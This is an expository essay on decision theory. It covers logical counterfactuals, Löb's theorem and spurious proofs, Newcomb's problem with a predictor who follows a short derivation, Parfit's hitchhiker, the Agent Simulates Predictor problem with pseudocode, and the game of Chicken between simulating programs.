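# Predictability through short reasoning, Troll Bridge, and how counterfactual reasoning fails in decision theory

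## How one agent's reasoning can bear on what another agent does

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among actions, given what it believes and wants. Most versions use the same procedure, which is to work out what would happen if the agent took each action and then choose the action with the best result. A claim about what would happen if the agent took a given action is called a counterfactual, and the procedure requires one for every action, including those the agent will never take. The procedure runs into difficulty when other people or programs can predict the agent's choice and act on the prediction.

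Predicting an agent's choice can take little computation. If the choice follows from a short argument, anyone can work through the same argument and reach the same choice without simulating the agent's whole mind. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent who takes an option because it pays 1,000 dollars more whatever else is true. Any other agent able to follow that reasoning can predict the choice and prepare for it. The first agent's choice then bears on what the second agent does, although no signal passes from the choice to the prediction.

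The underlying puzzle is how an agent can evaluate actions it will not take. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, pose it for a deterministic decision procedure in a deterministic environment, such as an algorithm running in a virtual world. To choose well, the procedure has to consider what would happen if it took each action, but its own code rules out all but one of them. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast this with a person playing a video game. The player is outside the game, which is a function from button presses to pixels, so it makes sense to ask what each button would do. An agent that is part of its environment has no such function to maximise, because its action is one more fact about the environment.

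It is logically impossible for a fixed program to return an output other than the one it returns, just as 6288 + 1048 cannot equal 7337. A counterfactual that supposes something logically impossible is called a logical counterfactual, or counterpossible.

### Causal and logical dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares use that same sum to distinguish two ways in which one fact can depend on another. In their example, two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both compute 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one display can be nearly sure that the other shows 7336 too. Neither calculator affects the other, but their displays are logically dependent because both follow from the same calculation. If a scribe beside one calculator copies down what it displays, her note depends causally on the display.

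Two calculators can agree without an ordinary common cause. Any two on Earth share some history of design and manufacture, so Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one on the far side of the universe, where another species has worked out arithmetic for itself, and the two still agree. Plain correlation is weaker than either kind of dependence. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, choosing a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

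An agent and its predictor are related much as the calculators are. The predictor may use a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a full simulation. As long as the method tracks the agent's reasoning, prediction and action tend to agree. Errors weaken this connection without removing it. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call it a common misconception that only perfect predictors matter. They give the example of programmers who know an artificial agent's workings well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them.

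Three decision theories handle such connections differently because each has its own rule for building the counterfactual. V denotes utility and E denotes expected value.

- An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) treats its action as a piece of news and asks how good the news would be. It ranks actions by E[V | act = a], the expected utility conditional on the action.
- An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) sets its action by hand in a causal model, updates whatever lies causally downstream, and holds the rest fixed. It ranks actions by E[V | do(act = a)], where "do" marks the setting by hand.
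- An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) sets the output of its decision procedure instead, and updates everything that depends on that output, causally or logically. It ranks actions by E[V | do(procedure = a)].

Suppose an exact copy of the agent is in another room and the payoff depends on what both of them do. A CDT agent varies its own action while holding the copy's fixed, so it takes into account combinations of actions that cannot occur. An EDT agent lets the two actions vary together because its own action is evidence about the copy's. An FDT agent does so because the same calculation produces both. EDT and FDT differ when an action is merely correlated with an outcome. In a standard example, a lesion causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Under the usual form of EDT, the agent should not smoke, because smoking is evidence of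 the lesion and therefore of cancer, whereas under FDT it should smoke.

FDT, however, relies heavily on counterpossibles. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of them, and call this the theory's main drawback relative to CDT. Their formula assumes a graph of which logical facts depend on which, and they do not know how to construct one in general. They also consider having the agent ask "what if I used a different decision function?" so that it need not suppose that its actual function returns something else. This does not avoid the problem, because a predictor forecasts the function the agent really uses, and the agent would still have to imagine the forecast of that function coming out differently.

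Their defence is that mathematicians reason comfortably about claims like "the twin prime conjecture is false", even though that claim or its negation is probably a contradiction. This helps with open questions, but less once the reasoner has a refutation, as an agent does when it has worked out its own choice. Soares and Fallenstein's paper on counterpossibles gives an example that covers refuted claims too. If P equalled NP (roughly, if every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve), the internet's cryptography would fail, and that conditional seems sound even to someone who imagines a proof that P and NP differ. People seem able to tell good counterpossibles from bad ones by intuition, but standard logic cannot separate them, which becomes clear when agents and situations are written as programs.

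### Agents and situations as programs

Let A() and U() be programs that take no input. A() returns the agent's action, and U() computes the whole situation and returns the agent's utility. U() may contain the code of A(), call A(), or in effect contain a description of it. Quining, a standard programming technique, also lets each program refer to the other's source code and lets A() refer to its own.

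In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov (2010) concludes that an agent should work out for itself how U() depends on A(), by proving statements about both programs. Giving U a slot marked "action" and having the agent consider each value in it can miss part of this dependence. Suppose U() contains a predictor that runs a second program, which computes the same output as A() but resembles it in no other way. The payoff depends on both the agent's action and the prediction, but an agent that considers only the slot will overlook the prediction. Searching U() for copies of the agent's code would also miss it, because the second program's code is different.

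The natural statements to look for have the form

A() = a → U() = u,

which reads "if the agent returns a, the utility is u". A proof search deals with predictors and disguised copies automatically, because a proof may use any fact about how the programs run.

The trouble is that the arrow in formal logic is material implication, so X → Y is false only when X is true and Y is false. If A() does not return a, then "A() = a → U() = u" is vacuously true for every u, whether u is a fortune or nothing. Once the agent proves A() ≠ a, it can also prove all of these implications, because assuming A() = a then produces a contradiction, from which anything follows (the principle of explosion).

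Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which this leads to a wrong choice. Three actions, High, Med and Low, bring utilities 3, 2 and 1. A search procedure has to find the best action available to a program that always returns Low. For each utility, from highest to lowest, it goes through the actions and stops at the first one that PA (a standard theory of arithmetic) proves to imply that utility. Suppose it tries Med before High. Because the program always returns Low, PA proves A() ≠ Med, and therefore A() = Med → U() = 3. The procedure then names Med as the best action, although High is better. The paper adds that the error does not arise when the procedure evaluates itself, but that version needs an oracle that can determine whether a proof exists, which no computer could supply.

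Logic gives too many answers about an action the agent doesn't take, and conditional probability doesn't easily fix this. An agent certain that it will not take a assigns the action probability zero. The expected utility conditional on a is then undefined, because calculating it requires dividing zero by zero, as Demski and Garrabrant point out.

Agents can nevertheless act sensibly on implications of this kind as long as they do not know their choice in advance. Nesov's agent might prove that A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000 and that A() = 2 → U() = 1,000. One of these is vacuous, but the agent cannot tell which until it decides. It returns 1, so the first implication is the informative one. The method is safe only while the agent cannot find proofs about its own behaviour, so it matters what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs.

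### What arithmetic can prove about its own proofs

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard formal theory of the natural numbers, with a fixed list of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems. It can describe programs because every computable function has an arithmetical formula that relates its inputs to its outputs, so "A() = a" abbreviates a sentence about numbers. PA can also describe proofs. Every formula and proof is assigned a code number, so the claim that a proof exists becomes a claim that a certain number exists. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) defines □P as the claim that some number encodes a proof of P.

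The notation ⊢ P means that PA proves P. This is a statement about PA made from outside PA, whereas □P is a sentence in PA's language, which PA may or may not prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives three conditions, due to the logician Martin Löb, that relate the two and hold for all sentences P and Q.

- **D1.** If ⊢ P, then ⊢ □P. When PA proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence has a proof.
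- **D2.** ⊢ □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). PA proves that a proof of an implication and a proof of its first half together yield a proof of its second half.
- **D3.** ⊢ □P → □□P. PA proves that if P has a proof, then so does the sentence "P has a proof".

A fourth principle looks just as innocent: □P → P, "if P has a proof, then P is true". Every theorem of PA is true of the natural numbers, so each instance of this principle is true. PA, however, proves an instance only when it already proves P itself. That is Löb's theorem:

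If ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P.

Löb published his theorem in 1955 to settle Leon Henkin's question about sentences equivalent to their own provability in PA. The theorem implies that PA proves every such sentence.

The proof also needs the diagonal lemma, which says that for any property PA can express, there is a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to "S has the property". Applying the lemma to the property "if PA proves the sentence, then P" gives a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to "if PA proves L, then P". The proof then runs as follows.

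1. ⊢ □P → P. This is the assumption: PA proves that a proof of P would make P true.
2. ⊢ L ↔ (□L → P). The diagonal lemma supplies L, which is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then P".
3. ⊢ □(L → (□L → P)). PA proves the left-to-right half of line 2, so by D1 it proves that this half has a proof.
4. ⊢ □L → □(□L → P). By D2, a proof of L would yield a proof of "if L has a proof, then P".
5. ⊢ □L → (□□L → □P). D2 again: given a proof of L, a proof that L has a proof would yield a proof of P.
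6. ⊢ □L → □□L. This is D3, and it supplies the extra ingredient that line 5 asks for.
7. ⊢ □L → □P. Lines 5 and 6 together: a proof of L would yield a proof of P.
8. ⊢ □L → P. The assumption in line 1 turns "P has a proof" into P.
9. ⊢ L. Line 8 is exactly the right-hand side of line 2, so PA proves L.
10. ⊢ □L. By D1, PA proves that L has a proof.
11. ⊢ P. Lines 8 and 10 give P.

The argument uses the assumption only at line 8, and it works whatever P is about. PA can carry out the same reasoning about itself, which gives the formalised version, ⊢ □(□P → P) → □P.

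Critch illustrates how strange the result is with the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers. If PA proved the seemingly harmless statement "if the Riemann Hypothesis has a proof, then it is true", PA would also prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis were false.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Let P be a contradiction ⊥, such as 0 = 1. Then □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which means that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves this sentence, it also proves ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, and an agent that relies on PA alone cannot rule out □⊥.

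Löb's theorem matters to decision theory because an agent that acts on proofs can make the theorem's assumption true through its own code. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) quotes Patrick LaVictoire's explanation that the theorem shows the basic self-reference in an algorithm that treats its own output as part of the universe. Let P be a sentence about what the agent's actions bring, and suppose that on finding a proof of P the agent would act in a way that makes P true. PA can often verify this by following the agent's code, so ⊢ □P → P, and then ⊢ P by Löb's theorem. This holds even if P was not a sensible thing to believe about the actions. P may even include an implication from a good action to a bad result that is vacuously true, only because the agent goes on to avoid that action. Demski and Garrabrant call the resulting proof spurious. Such a proof costs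 an agent five dollars in the five-and-ten problem and keeps another agent from crossing in Troll Bridge.

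## Newcomb's problem with a predictor who reasons instead of simulating

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds 1,000 dollars. Box B is opaque and holds either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice, put the million in box B if and only if she expected one-boxing, and left. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, 99% of the predictor's earlier forecasts were right. The payoffs in dollars are:

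| | Box B full | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Two-box | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

A CDT agent holds the contents of box B fixed, because her choice has no causal effect on them. If p is her probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so she takes both boxes whatever p is. For an EDT agent, the box is 99% likely to be full if she one-boxes and 1% likely if she two-boxes, so one-boxing is worth 990,000 and two-boxing is worth 11,000. An FDT agent gets the same figures, because the forecast depends logically on the output of her decision procedure.

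Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who favours one-boxing, still feels the pull of the argument for two-boxing when he imagines a friend who can see into box B. Whether the box holds a million dollars or nothing, she will advise him to take both boxes. Two-boxers add that one-boxers end up richer only because the predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that someone could devise a problem to reward any foolish rule, such as always taking the action that comes first in the alphabet. But they reply that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what the agent will choose, regardless of how she chooses it. They also point out that a CDT agent would sign a contract binding her to one-box if she could sign it before the predictor makes its prediction.

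### Predicting the choice by a short derivation

Discussions of the problem often suppose that the predictor, Omega, runs a detailed simulation of the agent. This may give causal decision theorists a reason to one-box. If the simulation is good enough, the agent can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulated one, and the simulated agent's choice causes Omega to fill the box. At even odds, one-boxing has a 50% chance of causing a gain of 1,000,000 and a 50% chance of giving up 1,000. Carlsmith objects that this argument works only if the simulated agent cares about the real one's winnings. The argument also fails if the predictor never runs a simulation.

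In an exchange with Carlsmith, Nate Soares describes Omicron, Omega's little sister and a less powerful predictor. Omicron could not work out what a person would draw on a whiteboard if told to draw anything, but she can easily work out whether the same person one-boxes. When the person follows FDT, the reasoning that decides the choice is only a few lines long.

1. The agent reduces the situation to two options, the payoffs in the table and a predictor who can follow her reasoning. The colour of the boxes and the mood she is in drop out.
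2. If her procedure returns "one-box", a predictor who follows it correctly has filled box B, and she gets 1,000,000.
3. If her procedure returns "two-box", such a predictor has left box B empty, and she gets 1,000.
4. The first amount is larger, so the procedure returns "one-box".

Omicron needs to know that the agent will describe the problem in this way, wants more money, and ranks her options by FDT's rule. Omicron can then go through the four lines herself and fill the box. Nothing in those lines depends on the agent's memories or taste in pictures, so Omicron can reliably predict which boxes the agent will take even if she is very bad at predicting what the agent will draw.

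This may look like an endless regress, with the agent predicting a predictor who is predicting the agent. Lines 2 and 3 avoid it because they are conditional. They match a forecast to each possible output, and the agent doesn't have to know the actual forecast before she can compare them. She does assume that Omicron can follow her reasoning, and Omicron makes the assumption true by following it. (An agent who can compute much further than her predictor may lose this connection.)

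A CDT agent is at least as easy to predict. She reasons that two-boxing pays 1,000 more whatever is in box B. Omicron works through the same reasoning, predicts that she will two-box, and leaves box B empty.

The predictor's decision procedure can also be quite different from the agent's. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes the agent's decision function as an input to the predictor's. Their actions are then correlated even though the two functions are different.

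How detailed a predictor's model must be depends on how the agent is likely to choose. Carlsmith imagines practising Newcomb's problem with play money, as many times as one likes. With nothing at stake, a player might decide by counting the letters in a sentence she has just made up, or spin round with her eyes shut and grab whatever she touches first. Only a very fine-grained model could predict such choices. Real money gives her a reason to calculate, so a predictor might predict the real round accurately but do poorly on the practice rounds. Carlsmith thinks one should still one-box in the real round, since only the correlation between choice and prediction under the real incentives matters.

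Soares makes a related concession about people who are still wavering between decision theories. Their choice may depend on their personality or on an argument they heard that morning, so it involves much more about them than a short derivation does. A reader of the exchange extended this to a case where Omicron can compute what CDT and FDT each recommend but cannot tell which one a given person will follow. Omicron's forecast then cannot depend on that person's decision to follow FDT, so she has no reason to become a one-boxer to influence it. A predictor who relies on the short derivation has to know that it will determine the person's choice.

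### Whether the person or the procedure controls the prediction

Carlsmith had argued that an agent can, for practical purposes, control events she has no causal contact with. His main case is a deterministic program and its perfect copy, each in a simulated room with the same inputs. Whatever one writes on its whiteboard also appears on the other's, however far apart they are. Soares replied that this conflates a whole person with the decision procedure inside them. Two complete copies would write the same thing, but Omicron and the agent share only the small calculation that settles whether to one-box. In Soares's view, that calculation controls the forecast, and the person is a longer calculation that contains it.

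He illustrates this with calculators. One person checks whether 7 divides 1331 and uses the answer to decide how to bet. Later, someone else uses another calculator to find out whether 1331 is prime, and the program tests division by 7 along the way. It would be odd to say that the longer calculation caused the bet, because the bettor used only a step the two calculations share. (7 does not divide 1331. The number is 11 × 11 × 11, so the second program also has to do a test that the bettor had no use for.)

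Soares's other example is a stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. Catching a stag takes both hunters, but either can catch a hare alone. Suppose a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and hunting stag alone brings nothing. A hunter who treats the other's move as independent should hunt stag only if she is more than 75% confident that the other will, since 4 × 0.75 = 3. If both know that they are doing the same calculation, each can rule out the outcomes where their choices differ and compare only 4 for stag with 3 for hare. Soares describes the players as recognising the game, doing the same sums with a little reasoning about each other, and reaching the same answer. Both moves follow from the same calculation, without either player controlling the other.

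Now let the same two people each draw a picture to make a child laugh, with a bonus if the pictures match. They might both aim for something obvious, as strangers who have to meet in a city might both go to the main station. Soares doesn't expect this to work. What each of them draws depends on a great deal that the other lacks, and the short calculation that coordinated the hunt has nothing to say about pictures. Players can therefore be logically dependent in one game and nearly independent in another, which makes it hard to speak of a single degree of similarity between two people. (Players who share only part of their reasoning within one game raise further problems.)

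Carlsmith found the stag hunt helpful but was not fully persuaded. He identifies with his full self, so if his procedure also ran in a squid-like creature ten light-years away, he would still feel as though he controlled something else. In the stag hunt, he could still think that if he hunted hare, a good enough predictor of him would probably hunt hare too, and this would give him a sense of control over the predictor's move. He also asked whether Soares controls the output of his own algorithm. Soares answered that it is the other way round. He cannot make the algorithm two-box, because he cannot make two-boxing pay more. He granted that if a predictor looks at a person and copies her answer, she controls the predictor. He also granted that someone still deciding between theories can fairly say that she determines what her procedure returns.

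Carlsmith suspected that they were close to arguing about wording, and he seems right about Newcomb's problem, since both of them one-box. The distinction matters more when working out which predictions would change with a choice. If "I control the forecast" means that anything about me would show up in it, the claim is false of Omicron.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The predictor in Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem has an ordinary motive, whereas the predictor in Newcomb's problem fills boxes for no obvious reason. An agent is dying in the desert when a selfish driver offers to take her to the city in exchange for 1,000 dollars, which she would withdraw once they arrive. The driver can't enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, being left to die is as bad as losing 1,000,000 dollars.

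At the cash machine, a CDT agent keeps the money because paying cannot cause a rescue that has already happened. An EDT agent also keeps it, because she already knows that she is safe and paying would only be evidence that she is $1,000 poorer. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that both agents can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly say that she will pay, and the driver usually leaves them there. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* notes that the CDT agent does worse when the predictor is better, since she treats every forecast of her action as fixed even if the predictor can inspect her decision process directly.

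An FDT agent pays, and comparing policies, which are rules that assign an action to each possible observation, is the easiest way to see why. Suppose the driver misjudges payers and non-payers equally often, 1% of the time. The policy of paying in the city loses 1,000 with probability 0.99 and 1,000,000 with probability 0.01, an expected loss of 10,990. The policy of not paying leads to abandonment with probability 0.99, an expected loss of 990,000. With the same losses and equal error rates, paying is better whenever the driver's accuracy exceeds about 50.03%.

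Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* writes the general rule in this form. (Logical decision theory is the family to which FDT belongs.) If Q is the agent's procedure and s is what she observes, then

Q(s) = π\*(s), where π\* is the policy π that maximises Σ U(o) · P(Q = π ▷ o).

The sum runs over outcomes o with utilities U(o), and P(Q = π ▷ o) is the probability of o if we suppose that Q returns policy π. The agent chooses a whole policy and then does what it prescribes for her actual observation, so seeing the city does not change her mind. The symbol ▷ marks a counterpossible, so it has no general definition yet, but Arbital describes versions that work in special cases. One adds "Q = π" as a premise to a proof system and derives what follows.

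The problem has almost the same structure as Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills box B if and only if she expects the agent to leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. CDT and EDT agents who see the million take both boxes, while FDT agents take only box B. Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to framing, because the hitchhiker story makes death vivid and refusing to pay would betray someone who saved your life. Carlsmith would remove the moral element by replacing the driver with an unconscious machine that requires only that the passenger burn the money.

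Arbital compares the hitchhiker to a central bank that wants traders to believe it won't rescue irresponsible institutions. When a large bank is about to fail, the benefits of that belief are in the past and a rescue looks much more convenient. Traders can predict this from the directors' incentives, without a detailed model of any director's mind. The comparison is inexact because real central banks also have reputations to protect over many rounds, which gives even a CDT agent some reason to refuse a rescue.

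Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself in advance to pay, it is rational to act predictably as though one had. They add that an EDT agent facing transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold, because seeing the contents makes her predictably worse off. Some causal decision theorists accept that the plan one should make beforehand differs from the act one should perform later. Carlsmith doubts that much is left to dispute, since everyone agrees that it is better to be the sort of person who pays, and the remaining question may be only whether to call the payment itself rational.

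### Dividing the problem by the predictor's accuracy

A common response to these cases is that real predictors make mistakes. Soares argues that this changes little. He says any problem with a fallible predictor divides into a case in which the predictor is accurate and a case in which she isn't. The competing theories all combine cases in the same way, so if they disagree about the whole problem, they must already disagree about the case in which she is accurate. He calls this a theorem, but says he has only jotted down what looks like a proof and has not had it machine-checked.

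Everyone agrees that the agent at the cash machine should keep her money if the driver misread her. If the driver was accurate, an agent who reaches the city and doesn't pay contradicts the description of the problem. Soares compares this to being offered a cookie or a bonk on the head and told that you are going to choose the bonk. Taking the cookie would make the statement false, and the example leaves open what happens then. The hitchhiker problem doesn't leave this open, because the driver leaves behind anyone who would not pay. So when the FDT agent imagines not paying an accurate driver, she imagines dying in the desert, and she pays.

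A causal decision theorist has reason to be suspicious of the division, because whether a forecast is accurate depends partly on the act. Newcomb's problem shows the difficulty in numbers. With the columns divided by accuracy, the payoffs are:

| | Forecast accurate | Forecast inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Two-box | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |

If the forecast is accurate with the same probability a in both rows, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000a and two-boxing is worth 1,001,000 − 1,000,000a, so one-boxing is better whenever a is above 0.5005. But a CDT agent can't use the same a in both rows, because she holds the forecast fixed. If p is her probability that the forecast was "one-box", it is accurate with probability p if she one-boxes and 1 − p if she two-boxes. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth 1,000(1 − p) + 1,001,000p, or 1,000,000p + 1,000,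 as in her original calculation. She can divide the problem by accuracy as long as the weights vary with her act, and she then takes both boxes. Using one weight for both rows assumes that the forecast varies with the choice, which is the point in dispute.

The hitchhiker's position at the cash machine is more extreme, because the driver has already predicted that she will pay. The prediction is therefore right if she pays and wrong if she doesn't, so she can't compare the two actions while holding the driver's accuracy fixed. Carlsmith saw that even a one-boxer could use this to justify not paying, by reasoning that if she walks away, she must be in the case where walking away was right. Soares replied that a consistent theory could work like that, but that its followers would expect to die in any future desert and would be easy to blackmail. He also thought they were wrong to treat the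 driver's accuracy as something they could control. When Carlsmith pointed out that EDT already one-boxes with an opaque box and two-boxes with a transparent one, Soares conceded that he should have described the theory he had in mind more narrowly.

The argument is stronger if "accurate" refers to the predictor's reasoning rather than to whether her prediction came true. Carlsmith suggested this reading because a driver who tosses a coin may be right by luck, which gives nobody a reason to pay. Soares also prefers it. In his simplified model, a predictor who reasons correctly 95% of the time and otherwise guesses by tossing a fair coin is right 97.5% of the time. They agreed that treating a predictor who is usually right as one who is sometimes infallible and sometimes guessing won't be harmless in every problem, though Soares thinks it is in simple ones where all that matters is whether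 the prediction is correct.

Whether the driver reasoned soundly was settled in the desert, so a CDT agent can assign the same probability to sound reasoning whether it pays or keeps the money. If the driver was guessing, an agent following any of the theories keeps the money. If she reasoned soundly, the CDT agent still holds the forecast fixed and keeps the money, while the FDT agent supposes that the forecast would have been different had it kept the money, and so pays. On this reading, Soares is right about where CDT and FDT differ. But he needs a separate argument that the FDT agent's supposition is correct, since the division by cases is equally compatible with holding the forecast fixed.

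William MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, that an agent who is certain what each option will bring should take the one that brings most, supports the CDT agent here. Soares denies that an FDT agent breaks the principle, because by her reckoning "in the city without paying" was never an option. He accepts, however, that it is fair to call it crazy to imagine one's location changing. Carlsmith thought an objector might go further and call the supposition false, which would be worse than odd advice about rationality. Soares agreed that this is a valid objection to the position he actually holds.

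The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls FDT's advice about transparent boxes "insane". He also asks why the agent has to suppose a mathematical falsehood when she could suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses the other option. That supposition is not a contradiction, because such agents are possible. But to use it, the agent would have to be uncertain what kind of agent she is, and on Schwarz's reading of Yudkowsky and Soares, an FDT agent is certain that she follows FDT. At the cash machine, the supposition would also conflict with what she sees around her, because a driver who reasons soundly does not bring that kind of agent to the city.

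## Agent Simulates Predictor and Chicken: when thinking longer loses

Omicron can predict an FDT agent because the agent compares her options before she knows what Omicron has forecast. An agent with much more computing power could instead run Omicron's reasoning itself, learn the forecast, and then choose. In the Agent Simulates Predictor problem, doing so costs the agent $999,000.

Gary Drescher proposed the problem in April 2010, and Vladimir Slepnev's *Example decision theory problem* (2011) brought it from a mailing list to the forum LessWrong. Drescher commented there that he had distilled a difficulty Wei Dai and others had already discussed in Prisoner's Dilemmas. His agent follows Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT, and can simulate the predictor completely. The predictor can't simulate the agent and knows only what decision theory the agent uses and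 roughly how much computing power it has.

### The two programs

*What a reduction of "could" could look like* writes Newcomb's problem as a program that calls the agent's code twice, once to fill box B and once to get the agent's choice. An agent searching for proofs about that program soon finds that one-boxing implies a payoff of 1,000,000 dollars, because both calls return the same choice. Agent Simulates Predictor replaces the first call with a weaker reasoner. In the version below, 1 means one-boxing, 2 means two-boxing, and the budgets are arbitrary.

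```
def Predictor():                 # budget: 1,000,000 steps
    search for a proof that A() == 1
    if the search finds one in time: return "full"
    otherwise: return "empty"

def A():                         # budget: 1,000,000,000 steps
    forecast = Predictor()       # run it to the end
    B = 1,000,000 if forecast == "full", otherwise 0
    value of action 1 = B
    value of action 2 = B + 1,000
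    return the action with the higher value

def U():
    B = 1,000,000 if Predictor() == "full", otherwise 0
    return B if A() == 1, otherwise B + 1,000
```

The run goes as follows.

1. Predictor() examines the code of A() without running it. Whatever B is, B + 1,000 is larger, so A() returns 2. That argument takes a few lines, and it rules out a proof of A() = 1 in any consistent theory. The search fails and Predictor() returns "empty".
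2. A() runs Predictor(), which uses up about a thousandth of its budget, and gets "empty".
3. A() values one-boxing at 0 and two-boxing at 1,000, and returns 2.
4. U() returns 1,000.

A() correctly simulates the predictor, which correctly predicts that A() will two-box. The error is in the two lines that assign values, where A() holds B fixed while it varies its own action. As Drescher puts it, once the agent has deduced the forecast, the forecast has probability 1 whatever action the agent conditions on. So an agent that was supposed to take account of logical dependence reasons exactly like a CDT agent.

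To earn the million, the agent has to settle its choice by reasoning short enough for the predictor to follow. It could note that a predictor able to follow its next line will fill the box if that line is "return 1" and leave it empty if that line is "return 2", and then return 1. This takes perhaps a hundred steps. Running the predictor afterwards does no harm as long as the agent one-boxes even on learning that the box is full. But the agent needs some idea of the predictor's abilities. If the predictor can't follow even this short reasoning, the box is empty anyway and one-boxing earns nothing.

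A reader of Slepnev's post asked whether the agent could discover this itself by proving that any decision based on too long a proof brings only 1,000 dollars. Slepnev answered that he would like a decision theory that did this automatically, but that the one he had formalised did not. It had no way to find a proof and then disregard it.

Repeating the game helps only up to a point. If the predictor looks at past rounds, one-boxing in this round causes a full box in the next, so even a CDT agent has a reason to one-box if it cares about the future. In the last round that reason is gone, so the agent two-boxes, and a predictor with very little computing power can predict this. If both sides know which round is the last, the same argument then applies to the round before it.

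Other readers thought the problem itself was at fault. One complained that it assumes the predictor's behaviour depends on the agent when we work out what the predictor does, but assumes the opposite when we work out what the agent does. That is a fair description of A(), but all three programs halt and the run contains no contradiction. Another argued that a predictor should be allowed to examine only an agent's strategy (which decision it makes on which observation), not the theory that produced it. This objection points towards a repair, because an agent that compared strategies would find that "return 1" earns more than "return 2".

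### Stronger axioms and longer proofs

The agent above runs the predictor to learn its prediction. Agents that act on proofs can fail in the same way, depending on what their theory can prove about the predictor's theory. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* compares two cases, using PA and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC is stronger, and it proves that PA is sound, meaning that whatever PA proves is true. In both cases the agent looks for a proof that some action brings $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first action for which it finds one.

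Suppose the predictor searches for proofs in PA while the agent searches in ZFC, up to some fixed length. ZFC proves that if PA proves "the agent one-boxes", then the agent one-boxes. The converse holds because the agent's search is finite, so PA can prove its outcome step by step. ZFC therefore proves that the agent one-boxes if and only if the predictor fills the box, and the agent can prove that one-boxing brings 1,000,000. It can't first find a proof that two-boxing brings 1,001,000, because it would then two-box, the box would be empty, and ZFC would be inconsistent. So the agent one-boxes and finds the box full.

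With the theories exchanged, the predictor searches ZFC proofs up to a fixed length, and an idealised agent searches PA proofs of every length. PA can verify the predictor's finite search, so the agent can prove what the forecast is. But PA can't prove that ZFC is sound, so the agent can't connect the forecast with its own choice. If the box is full, the agent proves that two-boxing brings 1,001,000. If the box is empty, it proves that two-boxing brings 1,000. The agent two-boxes in both cases. ZFC has a short proof of this, so the predictor leaves the box empty.

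A commenter on the post suggests that two-boxing may be correct for an agent that doesn't know whether the predictor's theory is consistent. The commenter still finds it worrying that the agent proves "one-boxing brings 0" and fails to prove "one-boxing brings 1,000,000". Proving both or neither would at least show that something had gone wrong, but proving only the first looks like ordinary information about an action the agent rejects.

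Some readers of Slepnev's post thought such a predictor had an unfair advantage, since it has an axiom stating that the agent's theory is consistent and the agent has no such axiom about the predictor's theory. Giving the agent a matching axiom would make both theories inconsistent. The complaint is reasonable for the second case, but it doesn't apply to the pseudocode, where the predictor needs no special axiom and the agent loses because of how it uses the forecast.

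### Chicken

In Newcomb's problem the predictor has no stake in the outcome. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare, that is, drive straight on. The payoffs to the driver choosing the row are:

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver dares |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0 | −1 |
| Dare | +1 | −10 |

Suppose one program, Darer, always dares. Another, Forecaster, runs its opponent's code to see what it will do, then chooses the best response. Forecaster finds that Darer dares. Swerving would then give Forecaster −1 and daring would give it −10, so it swerves, and Darer gets +1. Forecaster does worse than Darer, although it predicted perfectly and Darer didn't look at its opponent at all.

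When two Forecasters meet, each runs the other, which runs the first, and so on without end, so each needs a step limit and a default move for when it runs out. Suppose the default is to dare, and one Forecaster has a limit of a thousand steps while the other has a million. The one with the smaller limit runs out of steps and dares. The other has enough steps to simulate this, so it swerves. Its extra computing power prevents a crash, but it still loses 1, and the program with the smaller limit wins. The smaller limit is an advantage only when the default is to dare. If the default were to swerve, the program with the larger limit would predict that the other will swerve, and would win by daring.

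Always daring doesn't work either, since two Darers crash and lose 10 each. If a fraction d of the population are Darers and everyone else gives way to them, a Darer earns (1 − d) − 10d on average, or 1 − 11d. A program that swerves for Darers and agrees with its own kind to swerve earns −d. These averages are equal at d = 0.1. Below that share, Darers earn more, so when most programs are careful predictors, there is an incentive to use programs that exploit them.

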